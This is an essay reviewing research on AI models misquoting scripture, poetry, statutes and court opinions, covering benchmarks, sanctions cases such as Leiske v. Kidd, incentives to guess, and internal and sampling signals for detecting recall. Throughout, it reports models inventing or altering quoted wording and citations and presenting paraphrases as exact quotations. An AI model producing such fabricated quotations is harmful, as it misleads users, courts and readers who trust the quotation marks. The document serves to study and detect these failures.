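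In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied six leading AI systems under everyday conditions. They wrote 50 open-ended questions, such as a request for a hadith about intentions with an explanation, and had people in Australia and the United Kingdom put them to the systems. They based their conclusions on the five of ten question sets that received complete responses. All the systems repeatedly gave incomplete hadith references, while hallucinated content appeared only occasionally. Because the researchers graded accuracy and sourcing, a hadith with a changed word could pass on both.

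A test of Persian poetry comes closer to measuring exact recall in a recent model. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave models the poet's name and the first half of a couplet by Hafez or Saadi, and asked them to supply the second half without web search. Iranians often quote both poets from memory. A completion counted as correct even if up to about a fifth of its characters were wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 44.5% of 438 couplets by Hafez but only 2.6% of 498 by Saadi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only limited success even with Hafez. Several models did much better on Shakespeare's sonnets.

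The size of the gap is surprising, because Hafez and Saadi are both among the most famous Persian poets. It suggests that a model that quotes the Psalms well may not be able to quote Ezekiel. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suspect that the two poets appear with different frequency in training data, but they couldn't check because developers don't release the data.

A prose explanation of the missing line raised GPT-5.2's success on Hafez to 51.6%, but a paraphrase of that explanation brought it back to 44.5%. The original explanation probably helped because it shared some of the poet's words. Describing a line's meaning doesn't seem to help a model reproduce its wording, and the same may be true of scripture when a user can only describe a verse.

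None of these tests covers the Hebrew Bible in Hebrew or Hindu scripture in Sanskrit. For Buddhist texts, *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines how well models translate from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Translation is a different skill from recall, but the paper illustrates a difficulty with asking for such texts in English. In one verse, a speaker who has failed to sway the Buddha compares himself to a crow that pecked a stone. One published translation ends with the speaker leaving Gotama disappointed, and another with "I weary myself with Gotama". GPT-5.5's own translation has "the crow's offspring" flying away, which the paper's audit classes as a major error. If a user asks for the verse in English without naming a translator, a model may produce a new translation like this one, which will look just like a quotation from a published book.

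### Recognizing a verse and reciting it

Models are much better at recognizing the right text than at reproducing it. GhazalBench asked models to complete a couplet and, in a separate task, to choose its second half from three lines in the same metre. One wrong option came from the same poem, and the other was the line closest in meaning from another poem by the same poet. Most models scored far higher on the multiple-choice task than on completion.

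High scores on the Qur'an can also come from multiple-choice questions. More than half of the Qur'an questions in *IslamicMMLU* give a chapter and verse number and four options, which include the verse most similar to the correct one, a verse two places away and the answer that no such verse exists. The best model scored 99.3% on all the Qur'an questions combined. Choosing correctly requires only rough recall of each verse, or perhaps just of its opening, while reciting a verse requires producing every word without seeing the text.

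Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026), in *Visual Sanad*, tested recognition in a more practical setting. Many people see scripture on social media as an image with a quotation and a reference, and may ask a chatbot whether it's genuine. The researchers paired each of 100 verses from an English translation of the Qur'an with its correct reference and three wrong ones: a nearby verse, a more distant verse in the same chapter, and a verse in another chapter with some of the same words. They rendered each of the 400 pairs in six designs, some with decorative borders or a heading such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation". For each of the 2,400 images, a model had to judge the reference valid or invalid, or abstain.

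The table gives the share of wrong references that a model accepted as valid.

| Model | All wrong references | Nearby verse | Distant verse, same chapter | Similar verse, other chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 3.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 10.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 83.4% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 78.8% |

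GPT-4o rarely accepted a distant verse from the same chapter but often accepted one with similar wording. It seems to have learned roughly what each verse was about but not its exact text. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly avoided this error, but it still accepted about one nearby verse in ten and did worse than GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 also rejected almost none of the correct references, so it wasn't answering "invalid" whenever it was unsure. But the 1,800 invalid images contain only 300 different pairings of 100 verses, so a perfect score on them is compatible with an error rate of about 1% on other verses.

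The eight models with downloadable weights accepted between 52% and 99% of wrong references. Most of them could read the reference in the image but answered "valid" nearly every time. A warning not to trust decoration or headings made some of them reject more references but did not make them better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. After the warning, for example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL accepted 43% of wrong references instead of 52%, but rejected 46% of correct ones instead of 36%.

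The designs affected the models differently. GPT-4o accepted 13.0% of wrong references on a plain background and 17.3% with decoration and a neutral "verified" heading. Headings raised the acceptance rate of the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 from 69% to 89%, while an Islamic heading lowered that of the larger Qwen3-VL.

Every quotation in Visual Sanad has the right words, and only the reference can be wrong. So GPT-5.5's result doesn't show whether the model would notice a change in a verse comparable to "may" in place of "shall", let alone whether it could recite the verse. Judging the wording is harder. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Arabic model scored 81.4% on an IslamicEval task of telling verses from hadiths and correct quotations from incorrect ones, about as well as the strongest multilingual models in the comparison. On the competition's test set, a model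 that could tell verses from hadiths but called every quotation correct would have scored 70%.

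## Altered and invented wording presented as quotation

When a model can't recall a fixed text, it often puts other wording inside the quotation marks. The table shows four such errors, using hypothetical answers to a single request for what the First Amendment to the US Constitution says about religion. The relevant clause begins "Congress shall make no law respecting an establishment of religion".

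| Failure | Wording given as the First Amendment | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real passage with changed words | "Congress shall pass no law respecting an establishment of religion" | The text has "make" |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | "The government may not set up an official religion" | A fair summary, but not the wording |
| Real wording from the wrong place | "no religious Test shall ever be required" | Exact, but from Article VI |
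| Invented passage | "No citizen shall pay a tax for the upkeep of any church" | In no part of the Constitution |

Some misquotations in legal briefs predate the spread of AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, mentions an early brief that quoted the words "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings", where the source has "jurisdiction of". Their main paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), gives an example of a paraphrase presented as a quotation. A plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words aren't in the decision, although the Court did hold that judges have an inherent power to punish bad-faith conduct.

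When asked for Article 63 of a Chinese traffic law, DeepSeek-R1 also gave the whole of Article 62, so the extra wording was real but came from the wrong place. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana describes a lawyer who quoted an apparently invented sentence about a fiduciary's duty to inform beneficiaries and attributed it to *Hermann Hospital v. MEBA Medical & Benefits Plan*. The case is real, but the court couldn't find the sentence there or in any other case.

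Altered and invented quotations differ by degree. A search for a whole quoted sentence will miss a real passage that shares only half of it, so some quotations that look invented may be heavily altered. In IslamicEval, about two-thirds of the misquotations had no valid correction, which suggests that most were closer to inventions than to slips. One quotation can also contain several errors, as when a model attaches a real clause from one article to the text of another.

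### Why the failures look alike

A model learns quotation marks and citation forms as features of style. American court opinions cite cases in a standard pattern of names, volume, law report, page, court and year. Far more opinions contain this pattern than contain any particular case's page number, so a model can write a correctly formed citation to the wrong case. Liu and colleagues give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The citation even gives exact pages for the supporting passage, but the case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

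Phrases such as "subject to paragraph 2" occur in thousands of provisions, so a model can learn the style of statutes without memorizing the one a user asks for. GPT-4o's recitations of Chinese statutes, for example, scored fairly well for meaning but almost zero for matching phrases. Scripture has an equally recognizable style, so a verse with "thou" and "abideth" sounds like the King James Version whether or not it appears there.

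A misquotation can retain signs of careful copying. Lawyers write "[T]he" to show that they have capitalized a letter that was lower case in the source. For a benchmark, Liu and colleagues took a quotation that began with "[T]he" and changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The brackets remained, so the altered quotation still looks as if it was copied letter by letter.

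Readers have had good reason to trust these signs. People who can't remember the exact words usually paraphrase or look them up, and Liu and colleagues write that fabricated citations in court filings were rare before language models. A reader who checks may stop too early, after finding that the cited case exists and deals with the right subject. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research tools, describes errors involving real cases as potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

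### Do models misquote because guessing pays?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They argue that during training on text, a model can't always distinguish true statements from equally plausible false ones, so it will produce some false ones for statistical reasons. They add that developers later optimize models to do well on tests, most of which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

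Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from guessing and none from declining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

$$p-k(1-p)>0 \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the most influential existing benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

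The part about training applies very well to misquotation, because the wording of a fixed text is often arbitrary. A model could not infer from the rest of China's patent law that Article 20 has "procedures, time limits" where DeepSeek-R1 wrote "specific measures". A long passage also has far more plausible wrong versions than a date of birth does.

Recitation tests can reward inventing text over refusing. An invented provision can get a little ROUGE-L credit, while a refusal gets almost none and, in the test of Chinese statutes, counted as a failure. Training a model to do well on such tests would teach it to recite something every time. But it isn't clear that any developer does this, and most tests of knowledge don't ask for exact wording.

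My best guess is that models put altered or invented wording in quotation marks because quotations make an answer look well supported and graders seldom check them, but there is little direct evidence for this. The incentive to guess doesn't explain the quotation marks in an ordinary answer. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can only guess or decline, but one that doesn't know a statute's wording can also explain the rule without quoting it and get the same credit for the substance.

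A model can also misquote with high confidence, for example by giving a statute's superseded wording or by putting the familiar "love" in a King James verse that reads "charity". Penalizing wrong answers would train a model to abstain when its confidence is low, which should reduce invented passages more than these errors.

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, provide some evidence on guessing. They gave 21 models legal questions based on real American judgments and asked which cases the court had cited. The models couldn't look them up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8 out of 100. Chen and colleagues then counted how many of the low-scoring answers on this and two similar tasks named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty. The share was above 94% for 20 of the models and 89% for the other, GPT-5 mini.

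Instructing the models to act as legal research experts and list the cases directly probably raised these percentages. Some of the answers may also have been real, relevant cases that the court happened not to cite. When Chen and colleagues instead told models to admit uncertainty, the models fabricated less but didn't become more accurate, as one would expect if the habit of guessing and the lack of knowledge are separate problems. The experiment tested citations, so it is only indirect evidence about quoted wording.

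### False quotations in court

Liu and colleagues combined their own research with other collections and found over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations. They sort the errors into citations of cases that don't exist, case names that don't match the citation, wrong page numbers, real cases that don't support the point they're cited for, and verbatim misquotes, which are quotations whose exact words don't appear in the cited case.

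The separate category is useful because misquotes take more work to find than invented cases. A database lookup can show that a case doesn't exist, but checking a quotation requires the text of the opinion. However, the category doesn't separate changed words from paraphrases or inventions. The benchmark's artificial misquotes are narrower, since Liu and colleagues made them by replacing one or two words with synonyms and put changes of meaning in the category for unsupported claims. A filing that quotes "may" for "shall" would belong in both the misquote and unsupported-claim categories.

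Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the filings contain false quotations, but the French lawyer Damien Charlotin records false quotations separately in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Of the 50 newest decisions as of 30 May 2026, 14 (28%) involved false quotations, and five of those 14 involved no fabricated source. The percentage is rough because the 50 decisions cover only eleven days.

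The true share is probably higher, because a judge who discovers that a case doesn't exist has little reason to discuss the quotations from it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case of this kind, two lawyers relied on invented decisions and fabricated quotations from them. After the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases but only one false quotation.

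Opposing lawyers can miss false quotations too. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, they flagged one quotation that wasn't in the cited opinion. The judge had already found eight problems with the motion's authorities, including inaccurate quotations.

A false quotation can have serious consequences even when the cited case exists. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT submitted four false quotations. Charlotin lists no fabricated cases for that filing, but the court disqualified the lawyer from the case, barred them from practising before it for six months and referred them to the bar.

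Asking a chatbot to repair its own quotations is risky. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000. Unless a model has the original opinion in its input, it may just reconstruct the quotation again when asked to correct it.

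By October 2026, Charlotin's database had grown to 2,184 cases, according to the legal data company Vaquill. This count doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. More people are using AI and judges are looking harder for mistakes, both of which can raise the count.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models themselves were improving by giving 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations for invented cases and mismatched names. The error rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document. Citing less familiar cases can't fully explain the later increase, because the GPT-4o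 models cited the least-known cases.

The experiment didn't check quotations, and most of the court evidence concerns earlier judgments rather than statutes. Models may do better on statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models mentioned in their answers, including any quotations. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws. Many of the mentions were only names or numbers, so these aren't misquotation rates, but they are a reason not to apply case-law figures directly to statutes.

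### Removing the quotation marks in *Leiske v. Kidd*

A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows what can happen when a lawyer responds to fabricated quotations as if the quotation marks were the problem. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) of the Court of Chancery describes the events in a 1 July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* In January, the plaintiffs filed a brief with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The day after the defendants pointed out the errors, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version and admitted using generative AI to revise the original without verifying the citations.

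The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with the organization they serve. That 2002 decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported the argument.

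Will wrote that counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis", and ordered the lawyer and the law firm to explain why they shouldn't face sanctions. Both apologized, according to Law360. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court gave its final ruling on 13 November. It faulted the lawyer for failing to verify the brief but didn't penalize the firm, according to *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

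Anyone who quotes a case to support an argument claims both that the words are in the case and that the case supports the argument. Deleting the quotation marks withdraws only the first claim. That would have been enough for the sentence attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO*, which reasonably summarized the law. In *Leiske*, it left the more important error, the false claim of support, in place and made it harder to find. A reader can search a decision for a quoted sentence in seconds, but has to read the decision to learn that it doesn't support a paraphrase.

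The right correction therefore depends on the error. If the model changed a few words, the writer should restore the original, and if the wording is real but attributed to the wrong place, the writer should correct the reference. An invented passage should be deleted, along with the claim it supports if the writer can't find another source for that claim. The writer has to open the source to know which correction is needed, a step that seems to have been skipped in *Leiske*. A federal court in Oregon had already dealt with a similar shortcut in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in December 2025. Vaquill recounts that lawyers in that case deleted invented cases but left the accompanying statements of law, which the court called a coverup.

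### Misquotation by assistants that can search

Language models can misquote a source even when they are able to look it up. For a study published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited.

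The BBC's percentage doesn't separate quotations with a changed word from invented ones, or show whether the assistant had the right article in its input when it wrote the quotation. If the assistant had the article, the incentive to guess is a poor explanation for the error, because it could have copied the text. Perhaps a model condensing an article sometimes condenses the quotations too and leaves the quotation marks around them.

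In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and territory tested. The full report by the EBU and BBC examines direct quotations separately from general accuracy, since an answer can get the facts right and still misquote someone.

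Both studies are more than a year old, so the results don't show how often current assistants misquote. News articles also differ from statutes because publishers can correct them without issuing a new edition. A quotation that no longer matches the article may have been accurate when the assistant read it. A reviewer would need a saved copy of the article to check.

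## Whether a model can tell recall from reconstruction

A recalled verse and an invented one look the same on the screen. If something in the model marked the difference, software could warn the reader, or the model could. Researchers have looked for such a mark in three places:

- **Internals.** Do the computations inside a model differ between recall and reconstruction?
- **Behaviour.** Does the model act differently, for example by changing invented wording when someone asks again?
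- **Reports.** Can the model correctly state which of the two it is doing?

The answers can come apart, since a clear internal signal need not affect what the model writes about itself.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) says that knowing when to trust a model's output requires distinguishing recall from creation. For a fixed text, that distinction isn't enough, because a model can recall the wrong wording or reconstruct the right one.

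| | Right wording | Wrong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | John 3:16 in the translation the user asked for | Rule 702 with "assist", after the change to "help" |
| Reconstruction | "This Act may be cited as", from the usual template | A 15% tax limit in a treaty where the governments agreed on 10% |

A perfect detector of recall would approve the outdated Rule 702 and flag the correct opening of the act.

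### Token probability

The simplest internal signal is the probability that the model assigns to each token it writes. Nearly every token in a well-memorized passage has a probability close to 1, while probabilities are lower in new prose because several words could usually come next. The signal works well for long, distinctive passages, which is why Cooper and colleagues could use it to map memorization in books.

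Averaging token probabilities can hide a single doubtful word, though. Suppose a model writes a 50-token clause, giving 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token 0.4. The geometric mean is 0.97, but the probability of the whole clause is only 0.24. Checking the least probable token would catch the doubtful word, but it would also raise false alarms wherever the model splits its probability between a comma and a semicolon, or between two spellings.

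High probability doesn't prove recall. A model trained on enough legal text will assign a probability close to 1 to the correct ending of "shall enter into force on the day following its", even if the act in question wasn't in its training data. Comparing the model with one that wasn't trained on the act would distinguish recall from reconstruction, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization, but users don't have that second model.

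A high probability does not prove that the wording is right. In the King James verse about faith, hope and charity, a model could replace the first "charity" with the more familiar "love" at a probability of 0.9. It may then repeat "love" at the end of the verse with a probability close to 1, so only the first error would show any uncertainty, and only a little.

Even specialists can reach different conclusions about what a model has memorized, depending on how they test it. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) added 20 artificial texts to the data used to further train a 7-billion-parameter model. Whether the model appeared to have memorized them could depend on, for example, whether the test measured average probability over a fixed stretch of tokens or checked if the model wrote the text out.

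### Signals in the hidden states

Before a model produces its probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, for each token at each layer. To look for information in them, researchers train a simple classifier (a *probe*) on hidden states with known labels.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a probe can recognize memorized text in general. They paired memorized passages, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, with paraphrases in the same style. A probe can easily separate one such pair by picking up on particular words, so they trained it on several pairs and tested it on a pair it hadn't seen. They also ran the procedure on two sets of unmemorized paraphrases to measure how well the probe could do from wording alone. Wording was often enough, since in the middle layers of the largest model the probe told the two sets apart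 about 80% of the time.

Averaged over the layers, the probe's accuracy on memorized passages was still 19 to 35 percentage points above that baseline in three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In a larger test with 30 passages that the researchers had found in the training data, the gap peaked at 41 points.

Part of the gap doesn't come from memory, because an untrained copy of the smallest model, with random weights, still had an average gap of 19 points, against 32 for the trained one. But the untrained model's gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 64 points in the fourth layer. Training evidently adds something that the architecture and the wording can't explain.

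Rupa and Andy then removed the direction the probe read from the smallest model's hidden states at that layer. The gap there fell from 64 points to 16, but the model kept reciting, and its average probability per token fell by at most about 11%. The signal therefore accompanies recitation but does little to cause it. It could help an outside monitor with access to the weights, but the model itself may not use it to determine whether to quote.

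The contrast was also coarse. The real licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", while the paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A typical misquotation differs from the original by a word or two, so its hidden states could easily look like those of a memorized text.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also separates memorized from other sequences, in two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The better of two settings got an AUC of 0.81 for a Qwen model and 0.93 for a Llama model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen memorized sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen other one, so random guessing would get 0.5. According to *From Representation to Readout* (October 2026), it is unclear how the signals that a model has trained on a text relate to the internal representations behind memorized output.

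### Why wrong recall looks like right recall

Internal signals may miss the errors that matter most for famous texts. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, and are a much weaker indication of whether the answer is true. They had two models complete more than 12,000 factual sentences and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds.

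Some wrong answers have little to do with the subject. A model that has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Other wrong answers come from a strong association with the subject. Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, and his name appears with the city's so often that a model may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. To tell the two kinds apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

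For Llama 3, existing detection methods identified unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69, and the bottom of that range is no better than chance. After refusal training, a model declined to answer 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

About one in six of Llama 3's errors were associated errors, but these were concentrated among well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 14% of all answers were associated errors, compared with 1% for the least-read. Associated errors resemble correct recall partly because the researchers defined them by their reliance on the subject. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

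The result concerned single facts, so applying it to quotations is an inference, but the parallel is close. An invented subsection of an obscure tax law resembles "Portland", and a probe might well catch it. "Love" in a King James verse resembles "Chicago", because the model has stored the word but is using it in the wrong place. If the parallel holds, internal monitoring would work best on obscure provisions and worst on familiar passages quoted in the wrong version.

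Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest a more general limit on how well a model's hidden states can predict whether its output is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that refusing or making something up is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must encode it. Whether the output is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it. In the paper's experiments, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by no more than about 3 percentage points over the best prediction from features of the question, and for one group of questions they made predictions worse. For example, when an amendment to a statute takes effect, the model's quotation of the old text becomes wrong although nothing inside the model has changed.

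*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared hidden states with the information available from a model's output. One task was to tell whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base, which is somewhat like checking whether a cited case exists. Adding hidden states raised the AUC on this task by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. The identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, where there was more room, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06. Hidden states therefore contain extra information about errors, but someone who sees only the output may not be missing much.

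### Agreement between samples

A user of a commercial chatbot can't usually read the model's hidden states, but can ask the same question several times. The answers should match if the model has firmly stored one wording, and differ if it is composing the wording afresh. This works only when the model samples its tokens at random, since greedy decoding gives the same answer every time whether or not the model has memorized the text.

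Disagreement between samples doesn't prove that a model is reconstructing. In the *Great Gatsby* example, Llama 1 had clearly memorized the passage but spread its probability over the exact words and two close variants. Two samples would both give the exact words only 2.0% of the time and would match on one of the variants 2.6% of the time, so even matching samples would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Comparing samples word by word is more useful here because it would show that they agree nearly everywhere and identify the few places where they differ.

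Agreement between samples measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are, and they can be concentrated on the wrong text. If a model gives the old wording of a statute 95% of the time, seven independent samples will all give that wording about 70% of the time (0.95 to the power of 7). The samples would agree just as often if the model gave the current wording 95% of the time.

Repeated sampling can't detect errors that a model makes the same way every time. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 passages right on every attempt, gets 10 wrong in the same way on every attempt, and words the other 30 differently each time. Sampling will identify the 30, and a system that declines to quote them will be right on 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%. Even a thousand samples won't raise that figure. To do better, the system needs information from outside the model.

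Pooling different models supplies some of that information, because the other models will outvote a mistake peculiar to one of them, though not a mistake that comes from web pages they all trained on. The models tested on Colombian law, for example, usually shared their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Shared errors are probably rarer in free quotation, which leaves many more ways to be wrong, but a superseded wording or a popular misquotation is the sort of error many models would share.

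### Declining when outputs disagree

Rushdi and colleagues built their abstention wrapper on this second kind of agreement. Some of the seven outputs for each quotation were already public, and others came from their own runs of models from different families. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how consistently any single model repeats itself. The wrapper measures disagreement by how far the outputs differ from the majority answer.

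Rushdi and colleagues chose the cut-off with a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard way to estimate how high the true error rate could be from the errors in a limited sample. If the system answers 50 quotations and gets 3 wrong, its accuracy is 94%, and the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 15%. With 30 errors in 500 answers, the accuracy is the same but the bound falls to about 8%. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely, so they also made the bound more conservative to allow for the number they had tried.

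When the wrapper abstained on 14% of quotations, its accuracy on the rest passed the reference score from the IslamicEval leaderboard. At 44% abstention, its accuracy reached 94%. Out of 100 quotations, it would get about 53 right and 3 wrong, and abstain on 44. Under the decision rule described earlier, quoting at 94% accuracy is worthwhile if a misquotation is less than about 17 times as bad as no quotation, though some readers would put the ratio higher for scripture.

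The experiment used the competition's development set, which organizers release so that teams can build their systems. The answers to the final test set aren't public, so the comparison with the leaderboard is between scores on different data, as Rushdi and colleagues acknowledge. The statistical guarantee covers only quotations like those used to choose the cut-off. Those quotations came from small models, and a larger model might need a different cut-off.

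A bigger limitation is that the task was to correct quotations, and for most of the competition's misquotations the right answer was to say that they could not be corrected. If the development set has a similar mix, much of the agreement may have been on that answer. It is arithmetically possible that all 56 answers were of this kind. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a verse would be exact if seven models recited it identically. It would be simple to test this by running the same seven-way comparison on randomly chosen verses.

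### What models can report about themselves

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it is sure, and early results were fairly encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Kadavath and co-authors (2022) among the studies in which models could judge, with some accuracy, whether they knew the answer to a question. But this finding concerns answers, and a model can know what Article 5 provides without knowing its wording.

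*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models' statements draw on their own token probabilities. The study gave 21 open models pairs of sentences or words, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two options with its answer when asked which was better. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random initialization. The study found no such advantage.

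On grammar, the models' answers agreed only weakly with their probabilities, with a score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both were usually right, but often about different sentences. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the answers were more accurate than the probabilities.

The experiment didn't involve memory of any passage, but one of its tasks, choosing the better next word, is similar to answering a user who asks, "Is it 'drank' or 'have drunk'?" If the finding carries over, the model's answer is a new judgment based on the same training data. That judgment may well be good, but it doesn't show how probable the word was when the model wrote it. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and training a newer model to report its uncertainty could change the result.

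*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge in general by asking models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then measuring how often they did. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Predictions from a description of the situation correlated with behaviour at only 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the models did just as well, at 0.28, when asked about capable AI agents in general. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

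This test measured conduct, not recall, but it suggests one way a model's claim to know a text by heart could mislead. A model might claim to know Genesis by heart because it expects AI models in general to be able to quote it, and that expectation would be just as strong in a model that can't.

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) attribute models' overconfidence to memorization. They had models write science and engineering tasks that the models classed as feasible, then changed the terms, the numbers and the language of the instructions. The models called between 46% and 79% of the altered tasks infeasible. But they never checked whether any task was in the training data, and a model could have rejected an altered task because the changes made it odd.

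#### Memory of training text

Of these experiments, only the one by Prato and colleagues directly tests memory of particular training texts. They invented diarists, each with one to eight short diary entries, and trained models on every entry as a separate document. They then asked the models for all of one diarist's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and every entry was exact, a standard that suits fixed texts.

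Small models often produced a seemingly random number of diary entries, leaving some out or making some up. Larger models more often stopped after the right number, provided they had trained on enough diaries. Surprisingly, accuracy didn't fall when there were more entries to recall. It was higher when the researchers put all of one person's entries into a single training document, which is how a statute or a chapter of scripture normally appears.

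Models reciting laws can fail to stop in the right place, as when DeepSeek-R1 ran on from one article of China's Advertising Law into the fines from another. The diary results suggest that a model can learn where a text ends. However, the models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and their training included 90% of the questions with full answers, which gave them plenty of practice at the task. They also never had to state how many entries they remembered, so the results are evidence about their behaviour more than about their reports of what they remember. A model could stop correctly just because the end of the answer had become the most probable next token, though Prato and colleagues describe the result as an understanding of how much a model knows.

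#### Memory of the conversation

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) uses a test from psychology of reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish what one imagined from what one saw or heard. Six open models worked through pairs of words. The researchers supplied both words in some pairs, while the model generated the second word in others. The model then had to say where the second word had come from.

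When the question followed immediately, the models identified their own words 100% of the time, which isn't surprising because the word was still in the exchange. In the second experiment, the questions came after a block of pairs, and accuracy on the models' own words fell to 48%, about chance with two options. Accuracy on supplied words was 66%. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right raised accuracy on their own words from 38% to 57% but lowered it on supplied words from 76% to 57%. After the delay, the models' stated confidence no longer tracked whether an answer was correct.

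The experiments don't test memory of training text, because everything the models needed was in the conversation. They are still relevant to quotation. Suppose a user pastes in three articles of a treaty, the model supplies a fourth from memory, and twenty messages later the user asks for all four. A model that confuses its own words with the user's could present its reconstruction of the fourth article as part of the official text the user supplied. The models tested were fairly small by current standards, and the larger ones were better at reproducing the supplied words.

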